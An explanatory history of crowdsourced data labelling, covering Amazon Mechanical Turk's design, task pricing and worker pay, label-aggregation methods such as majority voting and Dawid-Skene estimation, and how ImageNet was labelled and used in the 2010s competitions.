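# Crowdsourced labelling and the management of human judgement in machine learning, from Mechanical Turk to preference training

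## How Mechanical Turk began and how a labelling task worked, 2001 to 2007

Crowdsourced labelling is the practice of splitting a large dataset into small questions and paying many people over the internet to answer them. Each answer is a label, such as "dog" for a photograph, and machine-learning systems learn from the labels. The best-known marketplace for this work was Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon opened it to the public in November 2005 and, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), closed it permanently on 30 September 2026. In between, researchers used it to label images, sentences and much else. Chatbot developers later paid people for their judgements in a similar way, when they began training models on people's preferences between two answers. An annotator is anyone who supplies such judgements, and a crowdworker is an annotator who picks up short paid tasks from an open online platform.

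Labels matter because of the way supervised learning works. A developer collects examples, say photographs, and people attach to each one the answer that the system ought to give. The model starts with arbitrary internal numbers, its parameters, and guesses badly. A training program compares each guess with the human label, measures the error and adjusts the parameters so that the error shrinks. In symbols, given examples x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for parameters θ that make the average error

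(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's guess and L measures how far the guess lies from the label. The formula contains the annotators' answers and no independent check on them, so a model trained on wrong labels learns the wrong answers. Developers then test the model on labelled examples that they held back from training. For that purpose too they need a ground truth, meaning a set of answers that they treat as correct.

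### Who labelled data before the platforms

Before such marketplaces existed, labels mostly came from people hired and trained by an institution, or from students and research staff nearby. One carefully labelled example is the Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described in 1993. It is a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English in which every word is labelled with its part of speech. Software tagged each word first, and annotators corrected the tags. The team compared this with tagging by hand in a trial with four annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, who first practised for 21 hours. Tagging by hand took them 44 minutes per 1,000 words on average, and correcting the software's tags took 20. They disagreed with one another on 7.2 per cent of words when tagging by hand and 4.1 per cent when correcting. Even at the faster speed, one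 pass through the whole collection would take about 1,500 hours of skilled work.

*Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data* (2007), by Su, Pavlov and colleagues at Yahoo, described two other arrangements that they knew from the company. A local service bureau coordinated low-cost contract workers, and trained in-house editors each did a lot of work but were expensive to recruit, train and replace. Neither workforce could grow quickly. In-house labels could also be wrong. Yahoo's own reference data, for example, included the brand in the model name of one children's shoe, "adidas Piccolo IV Infants & Toddlers", while outside workers voted for "Piccolo IV".

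Some computer scientists were trying to collect labels without paying for them. In the ESP Game, two strangers tagged the same picture and succeeded when they both typed the same word. Google based its Image Labeler on this idea and rewarded players with points. Amazon wanted a system that could handle almost any question, including those that didn't suit a game.

### From duplicate product pages to a public marketplace

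Mechanical Turk grew out of a problem in Amazon's own catalogue. Thousands of merchants were loading data for millions of products, and the same item often ended up with more than one page. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told the journalist Jason Pontin that software could help but could not find every duplicate. According to Pontin's *Artificial Intelligence, With Help From the Humans* (2007), Amazon began to develop a website where people looked at product pages and earned a few cents for each duplicate they correctly identified. Irani's *The cultural work of microwork* (2015) reports that Amazon's engineers had called the problem "insurmountable" for software, and that the website spared the company the expense of hiring and managing large numbers of temporary staff.

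IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* credits Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager, with the idea of having a central computer divide catalogue work among people. The computer might send one person a hundred pages for can openers and send other people different parts of the catalogue. Amazon applied for a patent on the general method, *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, on 12 October 2001, four years before Mechanical Turk's public launch. The blog Rough Type noted the grant on 27 March 2007.

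The patent already describes much of the later platform. A program splits a job into subtasks that anyone could do quickly without special training, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A central server sends each subtask to several people, whom the inventors call nodes, then combines their responses into a single result. The programmer can specify in code how accurate the result must be, how long a subtask may take and how much the job may cost. The server can combine responses by taking the most popular answer, giving more weight to people with a better record, or waiting until at least N of the M people asked agree. In some versions, a computer replaces one of the human nodes, and the requesting program would still receive its result in the same form.

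By the time the platform opened, Amazon had uses for it beyond finding duplicate pages. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both of Amazon, listed some of the early internal jobs in the magazine ACM Queue in 2006. Readers of Japanese looked at scanned book pages and reported whether the text ran across or down, so that text-recognition software could read it. Other people chose the best street photograph of a business for A9, Amazon's search company. Barr and Cabrera wrote that ordinary staffing could not handle this work because millions of units might arrive one day and an entirely different kind of work the next, and no employer could hire and dismiss people that quickly.

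Amazon (2005) announced the public service on 2 November with the phrase "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". Mechanical Turk is named after a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769. It toured Europe and beat most of its opponents because a human player was hidden inside the cabinet. Amazon's service likewise put up a mechanical front, which Barr and Cabrera wrote was there "to conceal, or abstract" the people behind it. But the workers were still partly visible, and within three weeks, Amazon observed on its blog, they had set up discussion forums and people were using the verb "turking".

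On 27 September 2006 Bezos presented the service at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described it as "human-as-a-service". Irani treats the talk as the announcement of Mechanical Turk, though the marketplace had been open for almost eleven months. According to Amazon's *We Build Muck, So You Don't Have To*, Bezos introduced it together with S3, which rents out data storage, and EC2, which rents out computing power. Hines (2006), in *Bezos Opens Web-Services Sharing for Profits*, quotes the aim of letting customers "pay by the drink", and programmers could pay for human judgement by the unit on much the same terms as disk space.

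### One task from posting to payment

Mechanical Turk's unit of work and payment was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Barr and Cabrera give the example "Is there a dog in this picture?" The requester, Amazon's name for the person or organisation that posted and paid for the work, wrote the question and instructions, set the price and decided how many different workers should answer. In 2006 the price could be as low as one cent. Before any work appeared on the site, the requester deposited enough to cover all the pay plus Amazon's fee, then 10 per cent.

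A requester can restrict a HIT to workers in certain countries, to workers who have passed a test, or to those above a given approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. The evidence that these filters picked out better workers was mixed from the start. In late 2006 Su and colleagues ran 11 experiments on a platform they call "System M", whose features match Mechanical Turk's. They set unpaid entrance tests of 20 or 21 questions and admitted workers to some batches by their scores. Stricter filters usually went with more accurate answers, but a worker's test score did not reliably predict their later accuracy. One worker sorted product descriptions into adult and children's items with 97 per cent accuracy in an unfiltered batch and 49 per cent in a filtered batch of the same kind. Most batches drew only ten to thirty people, so a few prolific workers could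 strongly affect the result.

A worker who gets past the filter sees the task in a list, with a short description, a sample, the price and the requester's chosen display name. Accepting the task starts a timer. The worker then submits an answer or returns the task. Under the platform's later rules, returning a task did not lower the worker's rating. Meanwhile, the requester's software keeps checking for finished work. Amazon releases the payment if the requester approves the answer, and the worker gets nothing if the requester rejects it. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, the platform in its later years gave requesters 30 days to decide and approved the work automatically if they did nothing.

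Requesters could find out more about workers than workers could about requesters. According to Irani, a requester received the worker's answer, the time it took, and a string of letters and numbers in place of a name. Requesters could screen workers, but Amazon's site gave workers no way to screen requesters. Barr and Cabrera mention that Amazon also kept statistics on requesters but did not release them. Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of the platform, told Irani that showing so little about workers left employers fewer decisions to make and prevented discrimination by race or sex. Her reasoning addresses the anonymity of workers, but not why Amazon kept requesters' records private. An employee of a crowdsourcing start-up bluntly attributed the difference to supply, telling Irani that workers were plentiful while Amazon had to work to attract requesters.

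When a requester rejected an answer, the worker was not paid for the time spent, and their approval rate fell, which could shut them out of later tasks. The requester still had the answer. Under a later version of the platform's Participation Agreement, the requester owned the work as soon as the worker performed it, whether or not payment followed. The agreement allowed rejection only "for good cause", but Amazon also declared itself no party to the transaction and declined to settle disputes, so the clause offered workers little practical protection. Workers could write to the requester, but the contact form disclosed their name and e-mail address. Irani, in an essay for the magazine Limn, found that requesters mostly did not reply personally. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned work on a large scale, told Irani that reading a worker's e-mail cost more than the task had paid.

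Workers could go unpaid even when everyone acted in good faith. Su and colleagues put each question to three workers in most of their batches and paid only those who agreed with the majority. If all three answers differed, nobody was paid. In a batch of 300 questions that asked workers to type a product's brand, their figures imply that about 40 questions produced no majority, so about 120 answers went unpaid regardless of quality. In a related task, two workers gave the model of a shoe, the "Lakai Men's Soca 2", as "Soca 2" and one gave it as "Soca". The researchers thought it hard to tell from the description which was correct. They also read the answers of five workers who scored below average on every task they seriously attempted, and found no pattern of dishonesty.

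### What a batch cost and what an hour of it paid

Suppose a requester wants labels for 10,000 photographs, asks three workers about each, and pays two cents a judgement. Amazon's documentation uses a project of the same size to explain how a job becomes 10,000 separate tasks. The 30,000 judgements cost $600 in workers' pay if the requester approves them all. Amazon's 2006 fee of 10 per cent would add $60. The last fee schedule, on Amazon's *Pricing* page, set the fee at 20 per cent, with a minimum of one cent per assignment (one worker's attempt at one HIT). Because 20 per cent of two cents is less than one cent, the minimum applies and the fee rises to $300.

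| Fee schedule | Workers' pay | Amazon's fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006: 10% | $600 | $60 | $660 |
| Final: 20%, at least 1 cent per assignment | $600 | $300 | $900 |
| Final, with ten photographs in each HIT at 20 cents | $600 | $120 | $720 |

The last row shows that a requester could avoid the minimum by putting ten photographs into one HIT. The 2006 figure may be too low for tasks this cheap, since System M charged Su and colleagues half a cent on every one-cent answer. At that rate, the fee on this batch would be $150. The final schedule, from 2015, also added 20 per cent to HITs with ten or more assignments, which does not apply to a batch with three assignments per HIT. SPSP's *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees* (2015) quotes an e-mail in which Amazon said that HITs with ten or more assignments were under 0.3 per cent of the total and mostly surveys.

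A worker's hourly pay depends on speed. At two cents a photograph, a worker who takes six seconds on each labels 600 an hour and earns $12.00, while one who takes thirty seconds labels 120 and earns $2.40. Both speeds are realistic. The best-paid regular worker in the experiments of Su and colleagues averaged 5.4 seconds a question, which at one cent each came to $6.53 an hour. On an unfiltered batch of hotel records, where workers had to decide whether two listings described the same business, average pay was $1.10 an hour, or one paid answer about every 33 seconds. Those times run from a worker's first acceptance to the last submission, so they include pauses but not the search for the task. If the requester rejects one photograph label in ten, the slower worker's pay falls to $2.16 an hour, and the requester saves $60 in wages on the batch and still has all 30,000 answers.

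## How researchers learned to combine cheap labels, 2008 to 2011

Requesters usually bought several answers to the same question because they expected some to be wrong. By 2008 researchers could buy thousands of labels on Mechanical Turk for a few dollars, but they didn't yet know how these compared with an expert's labels, how many each item needed, or whose answer to take when workers disagreed.

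### Non-experts compared with experts

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) used Mechanical Turk to collect new labels for five language tasks that experts had already labelled, with ten workers answering each item. Their most detailed comparison used 100 news headlines. Workers rated each headline from 0 to 100 for six emotions, such as fear and joy, and also rated how positive or negative it was overall.

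| Task | Labels | Cost | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | 0.694 correlation with experts | One expert: 0.603 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | 0.952 correlation with earlier ratings | An earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed with each other on 91% and 96% |
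| Say which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose the meaning of "president" in a sentence | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | Best software: 98% |

For the headlines, the researchers measured the correlation between a person's ratings and those of a panel of experts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A single worker averaged 0.433 and a single expert 0.603. The averaged ratings of four workers reached 0.613, so about four non-experts matched one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell short of one expert. Part of the gain comes from averaging, which partly cancels out individual quirks, so four averaged experts would probably have done better still.

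The workers' combined labels for the word "president" differed from the expert labels in only one of 177 sentences, and in that case the workers were right. The sentence began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The expert label described him as the head of a company, a meaning that nine of the ten workers had rejected.

All 21,690 labels cost $25.82. That total seems to exclude Amazon's fee, because paying ten workers two cents each accounts for the whole cost of the word-similarity task. The headline ratings cost one dollar per 3,500. Snow and colleagues counted four workers' ratings as equivalent to one expert's, which gave 875 expert-equivalent ratings per dollar.

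They also trained a simple program to predict a headline's ratings from its words. For five of the seven ratings, one set of worker labels produced a better program than one expert's labels. They suggested this was because several workers could contribute to one set, so their biases partly offset one another, while a single expert's bias affected every label. The programs were all weak, however. Even when they were trained on all ten workers' ratings, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.191 with the experts' ratings.

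### What a majority vote adds

Aggregation is any rule that turns several people's judgements into one label, and the simplest rule is to take the majority's answer. Suppose that three workers answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability p, and that they err independently, so one worker's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any one of the three could be the worker who is wrong, and each of those cases has probability p²(1 − p). So

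P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With workers who are right 70 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4 per cent. With five workers, at least three must be right:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula for the probability that a majority vote is correct, for any odd number n of workers who are each independently right with probability p. The formula sums C(n, i) pⁿ⁻ⁱ(1 − p)ⁱ over every number of wrong answers i below n/2, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i workers are wrong.

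Each extra pair of answers adds fewer correct labels than the pair before. For 10,000 photographs at two cents an answer, going from one worker per photograph to three costs another $400 and yields about 840 more correct labels, at 48 cents each. Going from three to five costs another $400 but yields only about 530 more, at 76 cents each.

Voting can also make labels worse. The gain from a three-worker vote is the three-worker formula minus p, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The last factor is negative when p is below one half. If workers are each right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time and a majority of five only 31.7 per cent. Accuracy could fall this low on a badly worded question, even if the same workers do well on the rest of the batch.

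The gain from majority voting also depends on workers making different mistakes. If every worker mislabels the same 30 per cent of the photographs and labels the rest correctly, a majority of any size is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single worker. If every worker mislabels the same 20 per cent and is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest, each still scores 70 per cent overall. A majority vote of three workers is then right 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent if all their mistakes were independent. With five workers the figures are 78.7 and 83.7 per cent, and no number of workers can raise accuracy above 80 per cent.

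Annotators do sometimes make the same mistakes. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. Workers may also confer. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018), a survey of crowdsourcing research, reports that 118 crowdworkers interviewed in India helped one another complete particular tasks. A requester who treats such workers' answers as independent may be counting one opinion several times.

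### A second label or a new item

Researchers can spend money on a second label for a photograph that already has one, or on a first label for a new photograph. To compare the two options, Sheng and colleagues took 12 existing datasets with known yes-or-no answers and simulated workers by flipping each answer with a fixed probability. They then trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of simple tests, on the resulting labels.

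When new items cost nothing beyond the label, the better choice between labelling new items and getting more labels for old ones depended on how noisy the labels were and how many items the model already had. In a mushroom dataset, with 100 items and workers who were right 60 per cent of the time, extra labels for the old items helped more. With 50 items and workers who were right 80 per cent of the time, new items helped more. Another example improves a model less when it already has many, so correcting the existing labels helps more if many of them are wrong.

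New items usually cost something, since somebody has to take the photograph or extract the product details. Sheng and colleagues tested a case where an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label. With five labels per item, the same budget covered half as many items, but a majority vote of five labels that are each 60 per cent accurate is right about 68 per cent of the time. Voting produced better models than single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

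They also studied which already labelled items should get another label. Choosing the items with the most evenly split answers did worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of labels, because most of the new labels went to a few contested items and none went to those where the first answers happened to agree on the wrong label. A better rule considered how many labels an item had, how they split, and whether models trained on the data gave uncertain predictions for it. When workers were right 60 per cent of the time, this rule gave an average model accuracy of 79.5 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for equal numbers of labels. The builders of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also varied the number of votes per image, stopping once they were confident enough about it.

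The simulated workers in these experiments were all equally accurate and made errors independently, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledged that real workers would not be like this. If three workers are right 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 80 per cent of the time. The requester would get better labels by using only the third worker's answers, but would first have to find out which worker was the most accurate.

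### Estimating each worker's error rates

A method for doing so already existed in medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were working on patient records, where several doctors might take the same patient's history and write down different answers. If they had known the true answers, they could have counted each doctor's mistakes. If they had known how often each doctor made mistakes, they could have worked out the most likely answers. They knew neither, so their procedure starts with a guess about the answers and improves both estimates in turn:

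1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a first estimate of the truth.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each worker's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is for each item, so that reliable workers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The general technique is called expectation-maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

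Suppose workers A, B and C each look at the same ten photographs and say whether each one shows a dog. All three agree on three photographs. B alone disagrees on three others, C on another three, and A on the last one. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each worker has a single accuracy and that half the photographs show dogs. We also add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each worker's record, so that a worker with no observed mistakes doesn't count as infallible.

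A matches the majority on nine photographs, so A's estimated accuracy is 10/12. B and C each match it on seven, so their estimated accuracy is 8/12. On the last photograph, A's vote is worth odds of 10 to 2, or 5 to 1. B's and C's votes are worth 2 to 1 each, and the method treats them as independent, so it multiplies their odds to get 4 to 1. A's answer wins by 5 to 4, and the estimated label changes. When step 2 runs again with the new label, A matches the estimated labels on all ten photographs, and B and C match them on six each.

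| | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy | Odds for A on the last photograph | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 83% | 67% | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| Second pass | 92% | 58% | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |

No label changes on the second pass, so this simplified version stops there. One reliable worker has outweighed two poor ones, based only on how often the workers agreed. A agreed with each of the others on six photographs, while B and C agreed with each other on only four.

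The same procedure fails if B and C share their mistakes. Suppose A is right about all ten photographs, and B and C are wrong about the same four. B and C then match the majority every time, and A matches it only six times. The procedure gives A the lowest weight, and all four mistakes remain.

Dawid and Skene's full method keeps separate error rates for each true answer. It also estimates how common each answer is. The probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

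πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

where πₖ is the share of items whose true answer is k, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is how often worker j gives the answer yⱼ when the truth is k. Someone who answers "dog" to nine photographs in ten, whatever they show, has no effect on the result, because that worker's term is the same for every possible truth. Someone who often mistakes wolves for dogs but never misses a dog is still useful, since the method can allow for the bias.

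Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third, more accurate annotator chooses category 2. Despite the majority vote, the probability that category 1 is correct is only 11 per cent, in large part because category 2 is four times as common in their example. If the two categories were equally common, the probability would be 34 per cent.

The method assumes that each item has one true answer, so it counts a worker as mistaken even where people have good reason to disagree. It has remained useful for questions with a definite answer. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2010), Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang pointed out that submitted work is hard to verify by hand. According to *Deep learning from crowds*, they used Dawid and Skene's approach to give every worker a single quality score, so that a requester could remove the worst workers.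 Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 crowdworkers labelling each example. They obtained a confidence estimate for every label at less than half the cost of using trained annotators. Vaughan cites a 2017 comparison of 17 methods built on the same loop, in which the best method varied by dataset and the original performed fairly well.

It was still in use in 2026. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares new methods with it and with later models that account for item difficulty or try to identify spammers. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), the two annotators are language models that classify comments in computer code. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority to start from, so the researchers used 400 human labels for the first estimates.

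### Gold questions and their cost

A more direct way to measure workers is to give them gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) described giving workers an initial training period and then occasionally inserting gold questions among the real ones. Some scholars later compared such checks to a manager supervising staff.

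Requesters can use the results to exclude workers or to weight their votes. Snow and colleagues weighted the votes. In the simplest form of their rule, a worker with accuracy a gets a vote of weight log(a/(1 − a)), which is zero for someone who is right half the time and negative for someone who is usually wrong. It would take eight workers who are right 60 per cent of the time to outvote one who is right 95 per cent of the time. Compared with plain voting, their weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 per cent on judging the order of events. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses one formula for this approach, which counts workers' errors against known answers, and for Dawid and Skene's, which has to estimate those errors.

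Gold questions cost money because the requester pays for answers that add no new labels. If one question in ten is gold, a batch that needs 30,000 real answers also needs about 3,333 gold answers, which cost $67 at two cents each. Someone trustworthy must also label the gold items beforehand.

A requester also learns little about any one worker from a few gold questions. Many of the workers who compared sentences for Snow and colleagues did only the minimum of 20 items. If one item in ten were a gold question, such a worker would see two, and someone guessing yes or no at random would get both right a quarter of the time. With five gold questions, that chance would fall to 3 per cent, but a requester who allowed no mistakes would also exclude 41 per cent of workers who are right nine times in ten. Even for a worker who gets eight out of ten right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for true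 accuracy runs from about 49 to 94 per cent.

The known answers can be wrong too. If the sentence about the Egyptian president had been a gold question, nine careful workers would have failed it, and the requester might have rejected their work.

### Evidence on workers' honesty

How much checking is worth paying for depends partly on how many workers try to cheat. In *Managing the Quality of Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2011), Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff wrote that "a substantial amount of workers appear to spam HITs" to raise their hourly earnings. Suri, Goldstein and Mason tested honesty more directly in *Honesty in an Online Labor Market* (2011), using two experiments that Vaughan describes. They asked 175 workers on Mechanical Turk to roll a die in private and report the number. Each worker received 25 cents plus 25 cents for every point reported, so a person who rolled a one and reported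 a six gained $1.25. Honest reports would average about 3.5, whereas the workers' reports averaged 3.91. Nobody could tell whether any particular worker had lied, but the reports were consistent with roughly a third of those who rolled a one or a two reporting a different number.

In the second experiment, 232 workers reported 30 rolls each, and the average fell to 3.57. Only three workers had averages clearly too high, and only one reported 30 sixes. A long run of high numbers is easier to spot than a single high number, which may have discouraged lying. But the researchers had also changed the pay to one cent a point, so a single false report could gain at most five cents, and the two groups took part at different times. The drop therefore can't be attributed to the risk of detection alone.

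Vaughan (2016), in tutorial notes also titled *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, cited this research against the "common myth" that crowdsourcing platforms were full of cheats, and concluded that workers were generally honest. The die experiments fit that view, but they measured lying about a private result, not carelessness or confusion in labelling, which can also lower the quality of a dataset.

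Even a small amount of lying can matter when a requester is looking for people from a rare group. Vaughan describes a 2017 study by Chandler and Paolacci that asked more than two thousand crowdworkers whether they were the parent or guardian of a child with autism. Among those who thought the answer might qualify them for another study, 7.8 per cent said yes, compared with 4.3 per cent of the control group. The difference suggests that at least 3.5 per cent of workers in the first group lied, and they would make up 45 per cent of those admitted (3.5 divided by 7.8).

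Vaughan found that higher pay reliably led workers to do more tasks, but improved their accuracy only in some studies. Higher pay seems to raise accuracy on tasks where extra effort can improve the answer. Extra effort could not help in one handwriting task, because workers read most words easily and could not make out the rest however long they looked.

### Cancelling answers that are likely to be outvoted

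Later researchers returned to the question of how many answers to buy, now with detailed records of how annotators worked. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) consider a platform that assigns each image to several annotators and takes the majority's answer. Before an annotator begins a task, a model estimates how likely that person is to disagree with the eventual majority. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the platform cancels the assignment.

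Suppose that 20 per cent of answers would be wrong, and that the model cancels half of those and 10 per cent of the good ones. The platform then cancels 18 per cent of all assignments, and the error rate among the remaining answers falls to about 12 per cent. But each item also has fewer votes, so cancelling too many can make the final label less reliable. Liao and colleagues search for the cheapest combination of planned answers and cancellations that keeps the expected error below a set limit.

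They tested the idea on records from a professional annotation platform, covering 196,446 tasks from one set of images and 16,000 from another. The main predictors of disagreement were ambiguous images, differences between annotators and fatigue during a shift. In simulations on these records, the method cancelled more than 35 per cent of the repeated answers and still produced the same label as the full majority vote for over 99.9 per cent of tasks. Because the results were compared with that vote, a mistake shared by most annotators would count as a success. An annotator whom the model expected to be in the minority could also lose nearly all of their assignments, including those where the majority was wrong.

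## How ImageNet was labelled and what it changed, 2007 to 2020

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, each labelled with the name of something it shows. Its builders used Mechanical Turk to buy several cheap votes per photograph, on a far larger scale than the experiments of 2008. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started the project at Princeton in 2007. According to Li and Krishna's *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022), the most popular dataset for recognising objects then covered only twenty kinds, and most researchers were working on algorithms, not data. Li thought no algorithm would cope with real photographs until it had learned from many more of them. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, recalls in Schwarz's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (2025) that "most people wondered why collecting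 a dataset would be intellectually interesting".

### Categories and candidate photographs

Li took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller began at Princeton in 1985. WordNet puts words with the same meaning, such as "German shepherd" and "Alsatian", into one entry and places each entry under a more general one, such as "dog". It has about 80,000 entries for nouns. Deng, Dong and colleagues introduced the dataset in *ImageNet* (2009) and aimed to find 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of these noun entries. Each meaning of a word has its own entry, which kept river banks separate from banks that lend money. But WordNet also supplied categories that few people would think of. One meaning of "keyboard" is a rack of hooks for keys, and one meaning of "box" is a marked area on a baseball field.

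Software then collected candidate photographs from search engines, which a 2009 ImageNet poster lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each query typically returned between a few hundred and a thousand results, so the team ran several queries for each category. For "whippet", the software also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it repeated searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category.

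Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reported that an average of 26 per cent of the candidate images in the mammal categories showed the right animal. The share was 80 per cent for the bottlenose dolphin and 1 per cent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

### Yes-or-no checks and the voting rule

Crowdworkers removed photographs that didn't show the right object. Each worker saw the definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate photographs, and clicked on those that showed the object, so workers didn't have to choose among thousands of category names. The ImageNet team encouraged them to accept objects that were partly hidden or in a cluttered scene, so that the dataset would not contain only clear, simple pictures. Some workers didn't read the definition, so the team added a short quiz about it.

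The number of votes per photograph depended on how difficult the category was. Fewer people can identify a Burmese cat than a cat, and six workers shown the same few photographs disagreed about which ones showed a Burmese. For each category, the team first had at least ten workers vote on each photograph in a random sample of the candidates. From those votes they calculated how likely a photograph was to belong to the category after any combination of early votes. They then collected votes on each remaining candidate until this probability reached a fixed threshold.

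| Votes so far | Probability that it is a cat | Probability that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One no | 7% | 23% |
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |

If the threshold were 95 per cent, two yes votes would be enough to label an image as a cat, while a Burmese cat would need more than three. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, which allows for differences between workers, the ImageNet rule counts every worker's vote equally, though it does allow for differences between categories. Like a majority vote, it can't correct a mistake that most workers share.

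The labels did well in the team's own tests. An independent group checked the photographs in 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent were correctly labelled. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, checked 1,500 photographs from the project's competition and found five errors, the same rate. Both tests seem to have measured whether a photograph showed the object named in its label, so a photograph could pass even if another category described it better. Later audits found many such cases.

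### Nineteen years of looking

Li's first plan was to have students do the checking. The team estimated the work for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three people checking every candidate, and each person checking two a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years.

That is 19 years without sleep, or about 83 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The estimate also assumed an optimistic speed of half a second per photograph, with no time to read definitions. Li concluded on the slide that no graduate student would want to do the project. Scholars who study machine learning as a form of management later discussed this calculation.

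The team also considered having software do part of the work. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) recalled their objection that a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of its time. The team turned to Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2008. A thousand people working without stopping at the assumed speed could finish the 600 million seconds of work in a week.

ImageNet contained no images in July 2008. By December it had 3 million in more than 6,000 categories, and by April 2010 it had 11 million in more than 15,000 categories. By August 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, an average of 650 per category.

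Li's 2010 slides list more than 25,000 workers, and Li and Deng later gave a total of 49,000 from 167 countries. Divided equally among the 49,000, the estimated 19 years of work would come to about 3.4 hours each, though crdowdwork is rarely spread so evenly. Li's 2010 slides show that the labelling began in the summer of 2008, although later accounts date it from 2007.

The number of candidates is less certain. In a talk transcribed by digitalcast.jp, Li said workers had helped to sort "nearly a billion candidate images". But at 10,000 candidates for each of the 21,841 categories, the total would be only about 218 million. The team would have kept about 6.5 per cent of that total, or 1.4 per cent of a billion. The larger figure may include downloads that no worker saw.

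### The 2012 competition

From 2010 to 2017 the team ran an annual competition on a subset of 1,000 categories. In 2012 entrants received 1,281,167 labelled photographs for training and a validation set of 50,000 more for checking their progress. The organisers scored each entry on 100,000 test photographs whose labels they kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if none matched the label.

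| Year | Entry with the lowest error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system using hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures for 2015 and 2017 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the earlier ones from Russakovsky and colleagues.

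Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it had an error rate of about 16.4 per cent on the test photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team. A second version, which used extra ImageNet photographs, reached 15.3 per cent. Li and Krishna write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41 per cent higher than the runner-up's, but that figure fits the reduction in errors, from 26.2 to 15.3 per cent. The second version's accuracy was about 15 per cent higher than the runner-up's.

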